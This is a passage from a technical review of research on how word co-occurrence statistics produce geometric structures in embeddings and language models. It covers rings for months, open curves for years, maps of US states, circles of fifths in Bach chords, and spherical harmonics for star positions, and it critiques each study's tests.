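With the hundred highest-scoring words as helpers, the reconstruction was very good. Karkada and colleagues also varied the number of helpers, H, and measured the error that remained after fitting the reconstructed month positions to the originals. They report that this error scales as 1/√H, so four times as many helpers halve it. The error in an average of H noisy measurements shrinks at the same rate, which suggests that each helper adds a rough estimate of where the months belong. The rate is only approximate, since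 the error fell faster, and to a lower level, with helpers from the top hundred than with words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

The selection uses the calendar order of the months to give the arrows their directions. It therefore favours words whose counts follow the calendar, which makes a ring in calendar order easier to recover. Repeating the selection with a shuffled calendar would show how much easier. The random helpers don't have this problem, and their error fell as well. The test on the full vocabulary also avoids it, because it involves no selection.

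### The same effect in analogies

Six years earlier, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, had found something similar for analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany". For each relation, such as capital and country, they removed every sentence containing both words of a related pair and trained word2vec on the rest. Their main corpus was three billion tokens of web paragraphs, of which they used 80%.

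Average accuracy on the semantic part of a standard analogy set fell from 51.9% to 43.7% on the web text and from 59.0% to 52.0% on Wikipedia. A harsher version, closer to the month experiment, removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list. Accuracy was then 41.2% on the web text and 52.5% on Wikipedia.

Removing sentences also makes the words rarer. To check whether this lowered accuracy, Chiang and colleagues added two new sentences for each one they removed, each containing one word of the pair. Accuracy was 43.9%, almost the same as without the additions, so rarity explains little of the loss.

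Accuracy on some relations fell much more than the average. For world capitals, it fell from 49.4% to 31.3% on the web text. When the retrained model was given Australia and Canberra as an example and had to find the capital of Spain, the two nearest words were Barcelona and Valencia, and Madrid came fifth. Madrid was still grouped with the large Spanish cities in the embeddings, but some of the information that distinguishes it from them was lost. A ring of months is also a coarse feature, and it could survive a deletion that blurs finer details such as the exact spacing.

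Chiang and colleagues attributed the robustness to what word2vec learns about individual words, since Madrid still occurs in the contexts typical of a capital. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) later gave a mathematical explanation. It models a vocabulary of 2^d words, one for every combination of d yes-or-no attributes. Deleting all pairs that differ in just one chosen attribute changes 2^d cells of the table, but the size of that change is only of order √(2^d), while the eigenvalues are of order 2^d. With eight attributes, the change is about 16 and the eigenvalues about 256, and the gap widens with every attribute added. Karkada and colleagues use the same argument for months, where it is stronger because the number of deleted cells stays at 144 however large the vocabulary is.

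Korchinski and colleagues also set the counts for the analogy pairs to zero in a table of Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and found very little loss of accuracy. In their simulations, the deletion added noisy eigenvectors. Embeddings with enough dimensions included these eigenvectors, and the analogies then failed. The month ring should have a similar limit, which is why Karkada and colleagues claim robustness only at moderate dimension.

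### What a fair prediction needs

The month-only recipe fails on the edited counts. The 12-by-12 month table is now all zeros, which predicts that all twelve months sit at the same point, but the embeddings still show a ring. The recipe works on the original counts because the month table and the embeddings both reflect the seasonality of the whole vocabulary. The table therefore summarizes the cause well but is not the cause by itself.

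This weakens the evidence from the earlier matches. The positions of the months in Gemma could match the table of month counts even if Gemma hadn't learned those positions from months appearing together. A model that had learned the seasons entirely from words like "ski" and "beach" would match the table just as well.

A fair prediction computes the leading eigenvectors of the full table and reads off the rows for the months. This takes more counting, and the result depends on the number of dimensions, which someone has to choose. But the prediction is more specific, because it gives every month its own position, including any irregularities, whereas the symmetric kernel can only give an evenly spaced ring.

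The abstract of Karkada and colleagues describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they deleted only the month pairs from the count table, which is a milder change. Removing a sentence about ski resorts in December and January would also remove evidence that links "ski" to both months. They also did not retrain a language model, so they showed robustness only for word embeddings. Large models also learn from longer combinations of words, which could make a ring more or less sensitive to missing month pairs.

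Retraining on altered text, as other researchers have done for numbers, would be a more decisive test if the alteration made the month-pair counts disagree with the counts of months alongside other words. One could swap "March" and "September" everywhere except in passages that mention two or more months. The month-pair counts would still follow the ordinary calendar, while the much larger set of counts with other words would have the two months swapped. If the vocabulary as a whole determines the ring, the retrained model should place September between February and April.

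## Historical years: a predicted open curve

Two years, like two months, appear near each other in text less often the further apart they are. But 2020 does not lead back to 1700 as December leads back to January. For this case, Karkada and colleagues derived a separate prediction, an open curve built from waves that do not fit into the list of years a whole number of times. Embeddings computed from Wikipedia follow the curve closely. In Gemma the comparison is harder to interpret because the model takes in a year one digit at a time. Work on other models also suggests that years are less evenly spaced than the prediction assumes.

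### Waves between two ends

Unlike the month table, a table of years does not wrap around at its edges, so 1860 has neighbours on both sides but 2020 has them on only one. Multiplying the table by an arbitrary cosine wave returns roughly the same wave in the middle of the list but distorts it near the ends. For an exponential kernel, this distortion vanishes at certain wavelengths, which the derivation gives.

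Put the years on a scale from −1 (1700) to 1 (2020), so that one unit is 160 years, and let the kernel be a single exponential, C(x) = e^(−|x|/s), without the extra copies that the months needed. With many closely spaced years, multiplying the table by a function f becomes an integral:

u(x) = ∫ e^(−|x − y|/s) f(y) dy

Differentiating the exponential twice divides it by s², except at y = x, where its sharp peak contributes an extra term. The result is u″ = u/s² − 2f/s. If f is an eigenvector, u equals λf, and the equation becomes f″ = −k²f. Its solutions are sines and cosines with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength) and eigenvalue

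λ = a² = 2s / (1 + s²k²)

This is the same formula as for the months. The ends determine which values of k are possible. At x = 1 every other year lies to the left, so u must be falling there at the rate u′(1) = −u(1)/s. Inserting a sine wave gives the condition

tan k = −sk

The cosines need one more step. Subtracting the average embedding left the other waves alone on a ring. On a line the constant wave is not an eigenvector, and the subtraction shifts every cosine up or down by a constant and changes its wavenumber. The condition for the cosines becomes

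tan k = k / (1 + s(1 + s)k²)

For s = 1, which means that the exponential shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 160 years, the first four solutions are these:

| Component | Wave | k | Cycles from 1700 to 2020 | a² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sine | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.391 | 45% |
| 2 | Cosine | 3.29 | 1.05 | 0.170 | 20% |
| 3 | Sine | 4.91 | 1.56 | 0.080 | 9% |
| 4 | Cosine | 6.36 | 2.02 | 0.048 | 6% |

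For years, sines and cosines alternate and have different amplitudes, so no two components form a circle. The wavenumbers also depend on s, unlike those for months. The first wave completes between half a cycle, if the kernel falls very slowly, and a full cycle, if it falls very fast. Years are therefore a stricter test in principle, because the same s has to match both the wavelengths and the amplitudes.

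### The shape of the curve

The first two components already give the curve its form. For s = 1 the predicted positions are:

| Year | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −0.73 | −0.54 |
| 1780 | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| 1860 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1940 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | −0.54 |

These points lie on an arch with its top at 1860 and its ends at 1700 and 2020. The first component peaks around 1984 and then falls slightly, so the ends turn inwards. The later components add smaller, faster waves, which are the ripples Engels and colleagues saw in their plots of years.

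In this plane, distances shrink toward the ends of the arch. The step from 1940 to 2020 is a little over half as long as the step from 1860 to 1940, although the two steps are the same length in the full embedding space.

The researchers chose where the list of years starts and ends, and s is measured in units of half the list's length. If the same counts gave s = 1 for 1700 to 2020, they would give s = 2.7 for 1900 to 2020, and the first wave would make 0.57 cycles instead of 0.65. Karkada and colleagues report that the general shape hardly depends on the start and end years, as the formula implies. The exact wavenumbers do depend on them, so they describe a particular list of years and are not constants of the model.

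### Lissajous curves and the World Wars

Karkada and colleagues took the years, each a single word, from the same 25,000-word Wikipedia table that they used for the months. Distant years occur together less often than chance would predict, so their M* is negative, while a plain exponential is never negative. The researchers therefore shifted the measured kernel by a constant before fitting the exponential. This doesn't affect the principal components, because subtracting the average embedding cancels any constant added to every cell of the table, but it gives the fit one more adjustable parameter.

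Since every component is a wave in time, plotting any two against each other should give a Lissajous curve. The curves close for calendar dates, where each wave completes a whole number of cycles, but stay open for years, where the waves don't. With s = 1, the second wave for years has 1.62 times the frequency of the first. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 trace such open curves, with proportions close to the predicted ones.

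Karkada and colleagues judge the match by eye for these curves, the three-dimensional shape and the table of dot products. They say that the wavenumbers and relative amplitudes appear correct but the absolute scale is off, as it was for months. They give no goodness-of-fit figure or shuffled baseline for years, whereas Storan and colleagues supplied both for months. One could easily get a figure by fitting a sine to the first component and comparing its k with the k that the fitted s requires.

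The curves have small kinks at the years of the two World Wars. Translation symmetry requires 1940 and 1943 to be as closely associated as 1840 and 1843. But Wikipedia has many articles about the Second World War that mention 1940 and 1943 together, so the rows for the war years are not shifted copies of their neighbours. Karkada and colleagues describe this as a weak breaking of the symmetry that distorts the curve only locally. Their explanation is plausible, and recomputing the embeddings without the war articles would test it.

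The smooth formula fails to predict the kinks, but they could become good evidence for the counting theory. Embeddings computed from the counts must have the kinks because the counts do, but a large language model need not have them. If a language model's curve bent at 1914 and 1939 by the amounts that the Wikipedia table gives, the bends would be hard to explain by a general tendency to put ordered things on a smooth line.

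### Reading the year off the embeddings

Gurnee and Tegmark had found that a linear probe can recover dates from a language model's internal state. If the components are waves, the probe can do this by adding them with suitable weights, a standard way to approximate a straight line that rises with the year. Each additional wave makes the approximation more accurate.

Karkada and colleagues proved that, for a cycle, the squared error of a probe on r components, as a share of the variance in the coordinate, falls at least as fast as 1/r. They tested this on years, using the Wikipedia embeddings for 1900 to 2020. For each r, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years, without a penalty on large weights, and tested it on 60 others. They repeated this 100 times. They report that the error on the training years follows the predicted scaling.

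The test error has a sharp peak at r = 60, where the probe has as many weights as training examples. Only one set of weights fits all 60 training years exactly, and it puts very large weights on components that are mostly noise. With more components, many exact fits are possible, and the one with the smallest weights gives a lower test error. This pattern, known as double descent, occurs in linear regression generally, so it is not evidence for waves in particular. The peak disappeared when the researchers added a well-chosen penalty on large weights.

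The 1/r prediction suits a ring better than a list of years. On a ring, a coordinate that climbs from −1 to 1 has to jump back to −1 where the ends meet, and smooth waves fit jumps poorly. One pair of waves leaves 39% of the variance unexplained and five pairs leave 11%. A list of years has two ends, so it needs no jump. In the same calculation with the open-ended waves for s = 1, the first component alone leaves about 5% unexplained and the first three leave under 1%, with the error falling roughly as 1/r³. This is consistent with the 1/r bound, which is only an upper limit. If the real error falls only as 1/r, the cause must be noise and irregularities such as the war years.

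The curve may be very crooked even though the year is easy to read from it. With the exponential kernel, consecutive year-to-year steps are almost at right angles in the full space (for s = 1, the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.003). The direction of time becomes visible only in the leading components, where the small steps add up. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* joins the representations of consecutive years from 1990 to 2024 with line segments, in five languages and three date formats, and treats segments that point the same way as evidence of a clear forward direction. On Karkada and colleagues' account, a measure like this could be low even for a model that represents the years well.

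### Gemma reads digits

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the words "In the year" followed by a year and recorded its internal state at the last token. They judge the resulting curve an excellent match to the predicted one. The months were a clean test because each name is one token, whereas Gemma splits 1735 into the tokens 1, 7, 3 and 5. The recorded state is therefore the one at the final 5, and information about the rest of the year has to reach that position from the earlier digits.

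In Gemma's table of dot products, years with the same ending, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, are much more similar than expected for years so far apart, and bright bands run parallel to the diagonal. The fitted kernel does not predict these bands, because it is an exponential that falls steadily, with no bumps at 10 or 100 years. Karkada and colleagues attribute the bands to the tokenizer.

This confound also has translation symmetry, because two years share a last digit exactly when the gap between them is a multiple of ten. The tokenizer in effect adds a second kernel that spikes every ten years, and its Fourier components have periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 years. Both kernels would pass a test that measured only whether similarity depends on distance.

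The slow waves can survive the ten-year pattern because, for s = 1, the first four have wavelengths between about 160 and 500 years. This would explain how Gemma's leading components can match the prediction while its table of dot products does not match in detail. Years that share their last two digits overlap more with the prediction, because they add waves with a period of 100 years and the sixth predicted component has a wavelength of about 106 years. One could remove much of the ten-year pattern by averaging Gemma's states over all years with the same last digit and subtracting that average from each of them.

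Models other than Gemma have the same problem. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as models that split numbers into single digits, and Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 as models that merge digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) finds that the number 100 takes three tokens in Gemma and one in Llama 3. Merging doesn't solve the problem for years, because a Llama 3 token holds at most three digits. The year 1735 becomes 173 and 5, so the last token is still a single digit.

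Models also seem to keep track of spelling well after the first layers. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the sampled layers of ten open models while the models compared pairs of years. One quantity the probes predicted was the number of digits that must change to turn one year into the other, which is 1 for 1735 and 1835. This measure became important in the later layers of several larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The result may partly reflect the task, because the models were asked to judge how similar the two years were.

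### Uneven years in other models

GPT-2 has a single token for each year of the twentieth century, so the problem does not arise. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, took the states for 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of the small version of GPT-2. Like Engels and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's state into separate features, to isolate the part that represents the year. The points form a bending open curve. To measure their order, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and computed each year's distance from 1900 along these links. Ranking the years by this distance gave a rank correlation with calendar order above 0.99. The open curve is therefore not a product of splitting years into digits.

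In GPT-2, recent years are spaced farther apart than earlier ones. If the co-occurrence of two years depends only on the gap between them, 1900 and 1910 should be as far apart as 1989 and 1999. Modell and colleagues got a nearly straight-line fit (a correlation of 0.99) only when they replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the gap from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times the gap from 1900 to 1910.

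Keeping only some of the components can't produce this stretching, because each wave that Karkada and colleagues predict is symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle of the list. The spacing is therefore equal at the two ends however many waves one keeps. The stretching has to come from the text, the network or the processing with the autoencoder. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 in advance, which counts in favour of their fit, but they compared only two scales, and another curve that speeds up towards the present might fit equally well.

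Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most models, the best predictor of the ratings was a distance based on the logarithm of how far each year lies from 2025, which makes years less distinct the farther they are from the present. When the prompt said "number" in place of "year", the logarithm of the number itself was the best predictor for most models. By a separate estimate, Llama 3.1 70B distinguished neighbouring years best at 2010, Qwen2.5 72B at 2020 and GPT-4o at 2024. These results come from the models' answers rather than their embeddings, but three embedding models also crowded the distant past and the distant future together. Li and colleagues suggest that future years are hard to tell apart because texts contain less information about each one.

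This is consistent with the idea that counts determine the shape, since people write about recent years in more detail and the counts should reflect that. But it casts doubt on the simplifying assumption that the counts depend only on the gap between two years. Measuring years on a logarithmic scale could restore the symmetry, but the years would then be unevenly spaced, and the formulas for k and a require even spacing. The remaining option is to diagonalize the counts numerically, as for the full month table.

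It is less clear why Wikipedia embeddings follow the symmetric prediction so well when GPT-2 does not. The difference may arise because GPT-2 learned from web pages, not Wikipedia, or because a comparison by eye might miss moderate stretching. The Wikipedia counts could partly answer this. If M* falls faster with distance for years after 1860 than for years before it, the asymmetry was already in the text.

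Another way to avoid the effect of shared digits is to leave the year out of the prompt. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) examined Llama 2 7B, which reads numbers digit by digit, on the release dates of songs, films and books. Most of the titles contain no year, so shared digits can't create the structure. At layer 16, five directions in the model's state separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Each direction responds to one stretch of time instead of rising and falling repeatedly like a wave, but this results from the analysis, which rotated the directions to make each one active for as few items as possible. A few slow waves added in the right proportions would also give a response concentrated in one stretch of time, so the finding is compatible with waves but can't confirm them.

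## US states, musical chords and stars: predictions from other symmetries

One number can locate a month or a year, but a US state or a star needs two. A musician can shift a chord up or down the scale, like a month through the year, but can also turn it upside down. The counting theory covers all these cases as long as M* stays the same when both words of a pair move in the same way. Those movements then determine the form of each component, so only its size depends on the counts. Researchers have tried the theory on states, chords and stars, with very different amounts of text behind the predictions.

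### US states: a map without word counts

Karkada and colleagues applied their theory to the 48 contiguous US states. The states are unevenly spaced, so the wave formulas do not hold exactly, and the researchers diagonalized a 48-by-48 table numerically. They filled that table from a formula:

M*(ij) = 10 × e^(−d/20)

Here d is the distance in degrees between the centres of states i and j, corrected because a degree of longitude is shorter than a degree of latitude. The researchers chose the 10 and the 20 by eye. They did not use word counts to build the table.

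A real entry of M* can never exceed 2, but the 10 doesn't affect the shape, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. With the 20, the association between two states shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 degrees of latitude, or roughly 2,200 kilometres, between them. Karkada and colleagues report that the predicted patterns hardly change with either number. Their distance formula also seems to contain a small error. It multiplies the squared difference in longitude by 0.78, the length of a degree of longitude relative to a degree of latitude, when the correct factor is 0.78 squared, about 0.61. This makes the model's map about 13% too wide, which is unlikely to matter in a comparison by eye.

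The theory predicts that the leading components vary slowly across the map. The states' centres span about twice the distance from west to east as from south to north, so the slowest wave should run from coast to coast. To check this, the researchers coloured a map of the country by each state's value on each leading component. They made these maps for the formula, the Wikipedia word embeddings and two Google models: Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, which has 308 million parameters and turns a sentence into one vector. They gave both models the phrase "The location of the US state" followed by a state's name.

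Karkada and colleagues found good agreement, again judged by eye and with a separate colour scale for each map. Word embeddings with few dimensions matched the geography better than those with many. The full tables of dot products are less tidy than the maps because they contain signals besides distance.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers left out the first component, which is high for states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, West Virginia and North Dakota. They again took each state's vector from the last token of its name, which is only "York" for New York but the whole name for Ohio. The largest difference among Gemma's 48 vectors therefore reflects how the tokenizer splits the names.

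Leaving this component out is reasonable, but it probably removes some geography too. Ten of the 48 states have two-word names, and seven of those are in the east, so a component that marks them overlaps with an east–west wave. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so the later ones can't contain the overlapping part. Repeating the analysis with only the one-token names would avoid the problem.

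Some geographic structure was bound to appear, given Gurnee and Tegmark's results with linear probes. Almost any table whose values fall smoothly with distance has slowly varying waves as its leading eigenvectors. The agreement therefore shows that the states' embeddings vary smoothly across the map, but it is little evidence of why they do. The Wikipedia table already includes the states, so the researchers could have diagonalized the real counts, although they would have had to deal with names like Washington and Georgia, which have other meanings, as "May" does.

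### Chords: transposition and inversion

Storan and colleagues studied chords instead of words. They used music-analysis software to split 371 Bach chorales into successive chords, ignoring which octave each note was in. This gave 24,374 chords of 92 types. They analysed the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords), which made up 78% of the total. They counted two chords as co-occurring if they were at most three chords apart.

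Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same number of semitones, the smallest steps on a piano. Moving up two semitones turns C major and G major into D major and A major, so under this symmetry the two pairs have the same M*. Inversion replaces each interval upwards with the same interval downwards. C major consists of C and the notes four and seven semitones above it. The notes four and seven semitones below C are A♭ and F, which together with C make F minor. Inversion therefore swaps major and minor chords. There are 12 transpositions, counting the one that moves nothing, and 12 inversions. For any two major or minor triads, exactly one of these 24 operations turns the first into the second.

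The table of 24 chords has 300 distinct entries. Transposition alone reduces them to 26 numbers: seven for pairs of major chords (0 to 6 semitones apart), seven for pairs of minor chords and 12 for mixed pairs. Inversion also requires two minor chords to have the same value as two major chords the same distance apart, which leaves 19. Storan and colleagues compared these symmetries with several alternatives by replacing every entry with the average for its group and measuring how much of the table's variation remained.

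| Rule for which pairs must be equal | Free numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| Major and minor chords alternate evenly round one circle of 24 | 13 | 0.699 |
| Each major chord shares a position with its relative minor (C major with A minor) | 7 | 0.632 |
| Moves that change one note of a chord at a time | 19 | 0.442 |
| Separate cycles for major and minor, one value for all mixed pairs | 15 | 0.440 |

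Inversion removes seven parameters and lowers R² by only 0.008. In a table of random numbers, 19 averages would account for about 6% of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near 0.822. The one-note moves are the best control because they also leave 19 parameters. They require the pair C major and A minor to have the same value as the pair D♭ major and A♭ minor, although the first pair shares two notes and the second only one. Their low score shows that having the right number of parameters is not enough for a rule to fit these counts.

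### Why the chords form a circle of fifths

With both symmetries, the theory places the major chords on one circle and the minor chords on another circle of the same size in the same plane. There are several such planes, numbered h = 1 to 5, and in each of them the angles are

major: 30° × hm + φ, minor: 30° × hm − φ

Here m is a chord's position in semitones, measured separately for major and minor from a fixed starting chord. The counts determine the offset φ and which plane has the largest eigenvalue.

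For the chorales, the largest plane is h = 5, where one semitone turns a chord by 150°, so chords a semitone apart are almost opposite each other. A fifth is seven semitones, which makes 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart, such as C major and G major, are therefore next to each other, and the twelve major chords follow the circle of fifths. The next two planes are h = 2 and h = 3, where a fifth is a turn of 60° and 90° respectively. Moving through all twelve chords by fifths goes round the circle once in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third, the same order as the leading waves for months.

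The predicted and counted positions in the leading plane have a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.40 when the chord labels are shuffled. In the second and third planes, the similarities are 0.94 and 0.80. As in the retest of months on 17 million words, the predictions and the embeddings come from the same table, so these similarities mainly measure the table's symmetry.

Storan and colleagues avoided this weakness in another test by splitting the chorales into two halves, estimating the symmetric table from one half and predicting the embeddings computed from the other. With the whole training half, the raw table predicted slightly better than the symmetric one. With only 12 chorales, the symmetric table reached a similarity of 0.89, the best score of any rule at that size, and the raw table needed about 50 chorales to match it. A false symmetry would have lowered the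 score by averaging together pairs that differ. The result applies only to one composer's chorales, but Lahnala and colleagues had earlier found the circle of fifths in chord embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs.

The trained model is ChordBERT, a network with 4.71 million parameters that learns to fill in missing chords. Storan and colleagues fed it the chorales and averaged its internal state at layer 3 for each triad. They chose layer 3 because its first two components fit the pattern of fifths especially well. The similarity between predicted and measured positions was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels.

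Storan and colleagues built the ChordBERT prediction from the dot products between the model's own 24 vectors, not from chord counts. They averaged the dot products that should be equal under the symmetry. The score therefore shows that transposition and inversion leave the model's similarities roughly unchanged. It could have been low if the model had treated major and minor chords very differently, but it can't show that the similarities came from co-occurrence. To test that, one could take φ from the chorale counts and check whether ChordBERT's circles have the same offset.

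### Stars: a sphere in the activations

Stars are a harder case because their names don't indicate where they are. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, examined seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, using 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each object into 25 prompts about its neighbours, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the model's internal state at the last token.

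They then used linear regression to predict each object's three coordinates on a unit sphere from the first eight principal components. They predicted each object with a regression fitted on all the others. In six of the seven models this worked well, explaining up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors as low as 12° to 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°.

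Leaving out one object at a time makes the task easier than it looks. When the regression predicts Orion's position, its training data already include Betelgeuse, Rigel and the Orion Nebula. A model that only grouped objects by constellation would do well if the regression could learn each group's position. Leaving out a whole region of the sky at a time would be a harder test.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich considered two other shapes. A flat chart would have one axis for right ascension, the sky's equivalent of longitude, which would jump from 360° back to 0° at one edge. They found no trace of this axis in the leading eight components. In a true three-dimensional map, each star's distance from the centre would reflect its distance from Earth, but they found no consistent relationship. Constellations were farther from the centre than stars, and objects that appear more often in text were slightly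 closer to it.

The sphere depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers kept only prompts that asked about close neighbours and mentioned the night sky, because these gave better results. On generic prompts about an object's age, discoverer or mythology, the leading eight components contained almost no information about position.

Of the seven models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had little sign of a sphere in its internal states. When asked directly for coordinates, it still placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions. A model can therefore locate stars accurately without a prominent sphere. The other models' direct answers were also far more accurate than their spheres. It remains unclear what the sphere does for the models. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also left open whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

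### Spherical harmonics

Storan and colleagues took up that question and argue that the models contain a series of patterns called spherical harmonics, not just a sphere. These patterns play the same role on a sphere as sine and cosine waves do on a circle. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) uses them to describe locations on Earth for a system that works out where a photograph was taken, and calls them a "Fourier-like basis on the sphere".

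Spherical harmonics are grouped by degree. Degree 0 is constant over the sphere. Degree 1 has three patterns, which are the x, y and z coordinates of a point. The z pattern falls from its highest value at the north pole to its lowest at the south pole. Degree 2 has five patterns. One of them, 3z² − 1, is positive around both poles and negative in a band around the equator. Degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 patterns, and their positive and negative patches get smaller as ℓ increases.

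If the M* value of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the spherical harmonics are its eigenvectors. This is exact only for points spread evenly over the whole sphere, so Storan and colleagues gave less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky. All the patterns of one degree have the same eigenvalue:

c(ℓ) = ½ ∫ C(t) Pℓ(t) dt, for t from −1 to 1

Here t is the cosine of the angle between the objects, C(t) is the kernel, and Pℓ is a Legendre polynomial, with P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2.

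Suppose, for example, that the kernel is ½e^t. Its value is 1.36 for objects in the same place, 0.5 for objects 90° apart and 0.18 for objects on opposite sides of the sky. The eigenvalues for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are 0.184, 0.036 and 0.005. Multiplying each eigenvalue by its number of patterns gives degree 1 72% of the variance, degree 2 23% and degree 3 5%. If the kernel is instead a straight line in t, only degree 1 remains and the points lie on a perfectly round sphere.

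The degree-1 patterns form the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. Adding the degree-2 patterns bends it into five more dimensions, much as the six-month wave bends the ring of months into a saddle. Storan and colleagues write that the representation "is not a sphere", but the two accounts are closer than that suggests, because each point of the sky still has its own place on a closed surface. The original regression could not have detected the bending because it tested only for the three coordinates.

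To look for higher degrees, Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. A clean result would have three components of degree 1, then five of degree 2, then seven of degree 3. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the first four components are mostly degree 1, the next four are mostly degree 2, and degree 3 starts after that. The extra degree-1 component arises because a direction that separates stars from constellations is mixed in with the sphere. Five of the seven models have roughly this order. Mixtral-8x22B is borderline, and in gpt-oss-120b the degrees are scrambled.

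This is good evidence that the surface bends in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence of symmetry, since the angle between two objects accounts for only 49% of the variation in their similarity in Mistral Large 2, whereas separation accounts for 87% in the month counts. The evidence also doesn't involve text, so the bending could arise inside the network even if co-occurrence played no part. A network that stored x, y and z and then passed them through its nonlinear layers would produce products such as xy and z², which are degree-2 patterns.

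### Positions from four astronomy books

To connect the sphere to text, Storan and colleagues looked for books in which stars that are close together in the sky appear close together on the page. They computed M* for the objects in each of 24 public-domain astronomy books, counting pairs of words up to 30 places apart. For each book they measured D, the correlation across pairs of objects between M* and the cosine of the angle separating them. They kept a book if fewer than 5% of random rearrangements of the sky gave a D at least as high.

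Four books passed, with D between 0.22 and 0.45: two by Olcott (1907 and 1912), one by Serviss (1888) and one by Bonwick (1866). All are guides to observing the sky. Together they contain 131,000 tokens and 39 objects that occur often enough to analyse. In text8, the Wikipedia sample that had been large enough for the months of the year, D was 0.01. Storan and colleagues attribute the low value to star names with other meanings, such as Algol, Peacock and Mimosa.

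They compared the positions predicted by degree 1 and degree 2 with the components from the four guides and from Mistral Large 2, in both cases after rotating the predictions into the best alignment. For baselines, they repeated the procedure with the objects shuffled.

| Data | Degree | Cosine similarity | Average when shuffled | 95% of shuffles below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four star guides | 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
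| Four star guides | 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

A cosine of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of about 57°, so the guides recover only the rough layout of the sky. Even that is notable, because the word counts come from just 131,000 tokens and contain no coordinates.

The book selection makes the degree-1 score hard to interpret. The degree-1 eigenvalue is an average of the kernel multiplied by t, and D measures how closely M* follows t, so choosing books with a high D amounts to choosing books with a strong degree-1 signal. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because the researchers shuffled after selecting the books. It would be fairer to rearrange the sky first, select from the 24 books again and then compute the score.

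Chance alone is unlikely to explain the four books, however. Among 24 books without any signal, about one would pass the 5% threshold, while all four had p-values of 0.01 or less. The degree-2 score is a more independent check because the selection wasn't based directly on it, but it only just exceeds the range of the shuffles.

Storan and colleagues suggest that the guides score lower than the model because they are short. They treated the kernel fitted to the guides as the truth, simulated random counts from it 1,000 times and scored each simulation. At the size of the real corpus, 90% of the simulations scored between 0.27 and 0.56. Simulations reached Mistral's 0.92 at 32 to 64 times that size, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens, and a large model could easily have been trained on that much relevant text. The low score is therefore compatible with the theory. The real guides scored higher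 than about 93% of the simulations of the same size, as one would expect if the selection had favoured books whose counts happened to match the sky unusually well.

The failure of text8 raises a more basic difficulty with the theory, which gives each word one fixed vector based on all its occurrences. In general text, the occurrences of star names don't reflect the stars' positions in the sky. A model like Mistral is trained on far more general text than star guides, so to form the sphere from co-occurrence, it would have to separate the counts for Algol the star from those for Algol the programming language. Large models can do this from context, and the sphere appears when the prompt mentions the night sky. Storan and colleagues therefore refer to "effective" statistics, but the theory gives no way to calculate them for a given prompt.

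### Which tests could have failed

The test on US states was the least likely to fail. Its table came from distances on a map, its parameters were chosen by eye, and the researchers removed the component that did not fit. It would have failed only if the states' embeddings had varied irregularly across the country. The ChordBERT test was riskier, since the model's similarities might not have been symmetric under inversion, but any symmetric set of similarities would have passed, whatever its origin. The search for harmonics in the seven models was riskier still because it compared their components with star positions that astronomers had measured independently, and gpt-oss-120b failed.

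The test on held-out chorales is the most convincing of those that used counts, because its predictions had to match music that wasn't used to make them, and rules with as many free parameters could have done equally well. The test on star guides could also have failed, as it did for most of the 24 books, but discarding those books made success much more likely for the rest.

None of these tests used counts to predict the details of a trained language model. The stars offer a way to do this, because the kernel from the star guides gives a ratio of degree-1 to degree-2 variance that one can compare with the models' activations without further fitting. Storan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the kernels from the guides and from Mistral. This is encouraging, but two curves that both fall smoothly with angle will correlate strongly even if their degree-2 parts differ a good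 deal.

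## Taxonomies, paired attributes and the dimensions each concept receives

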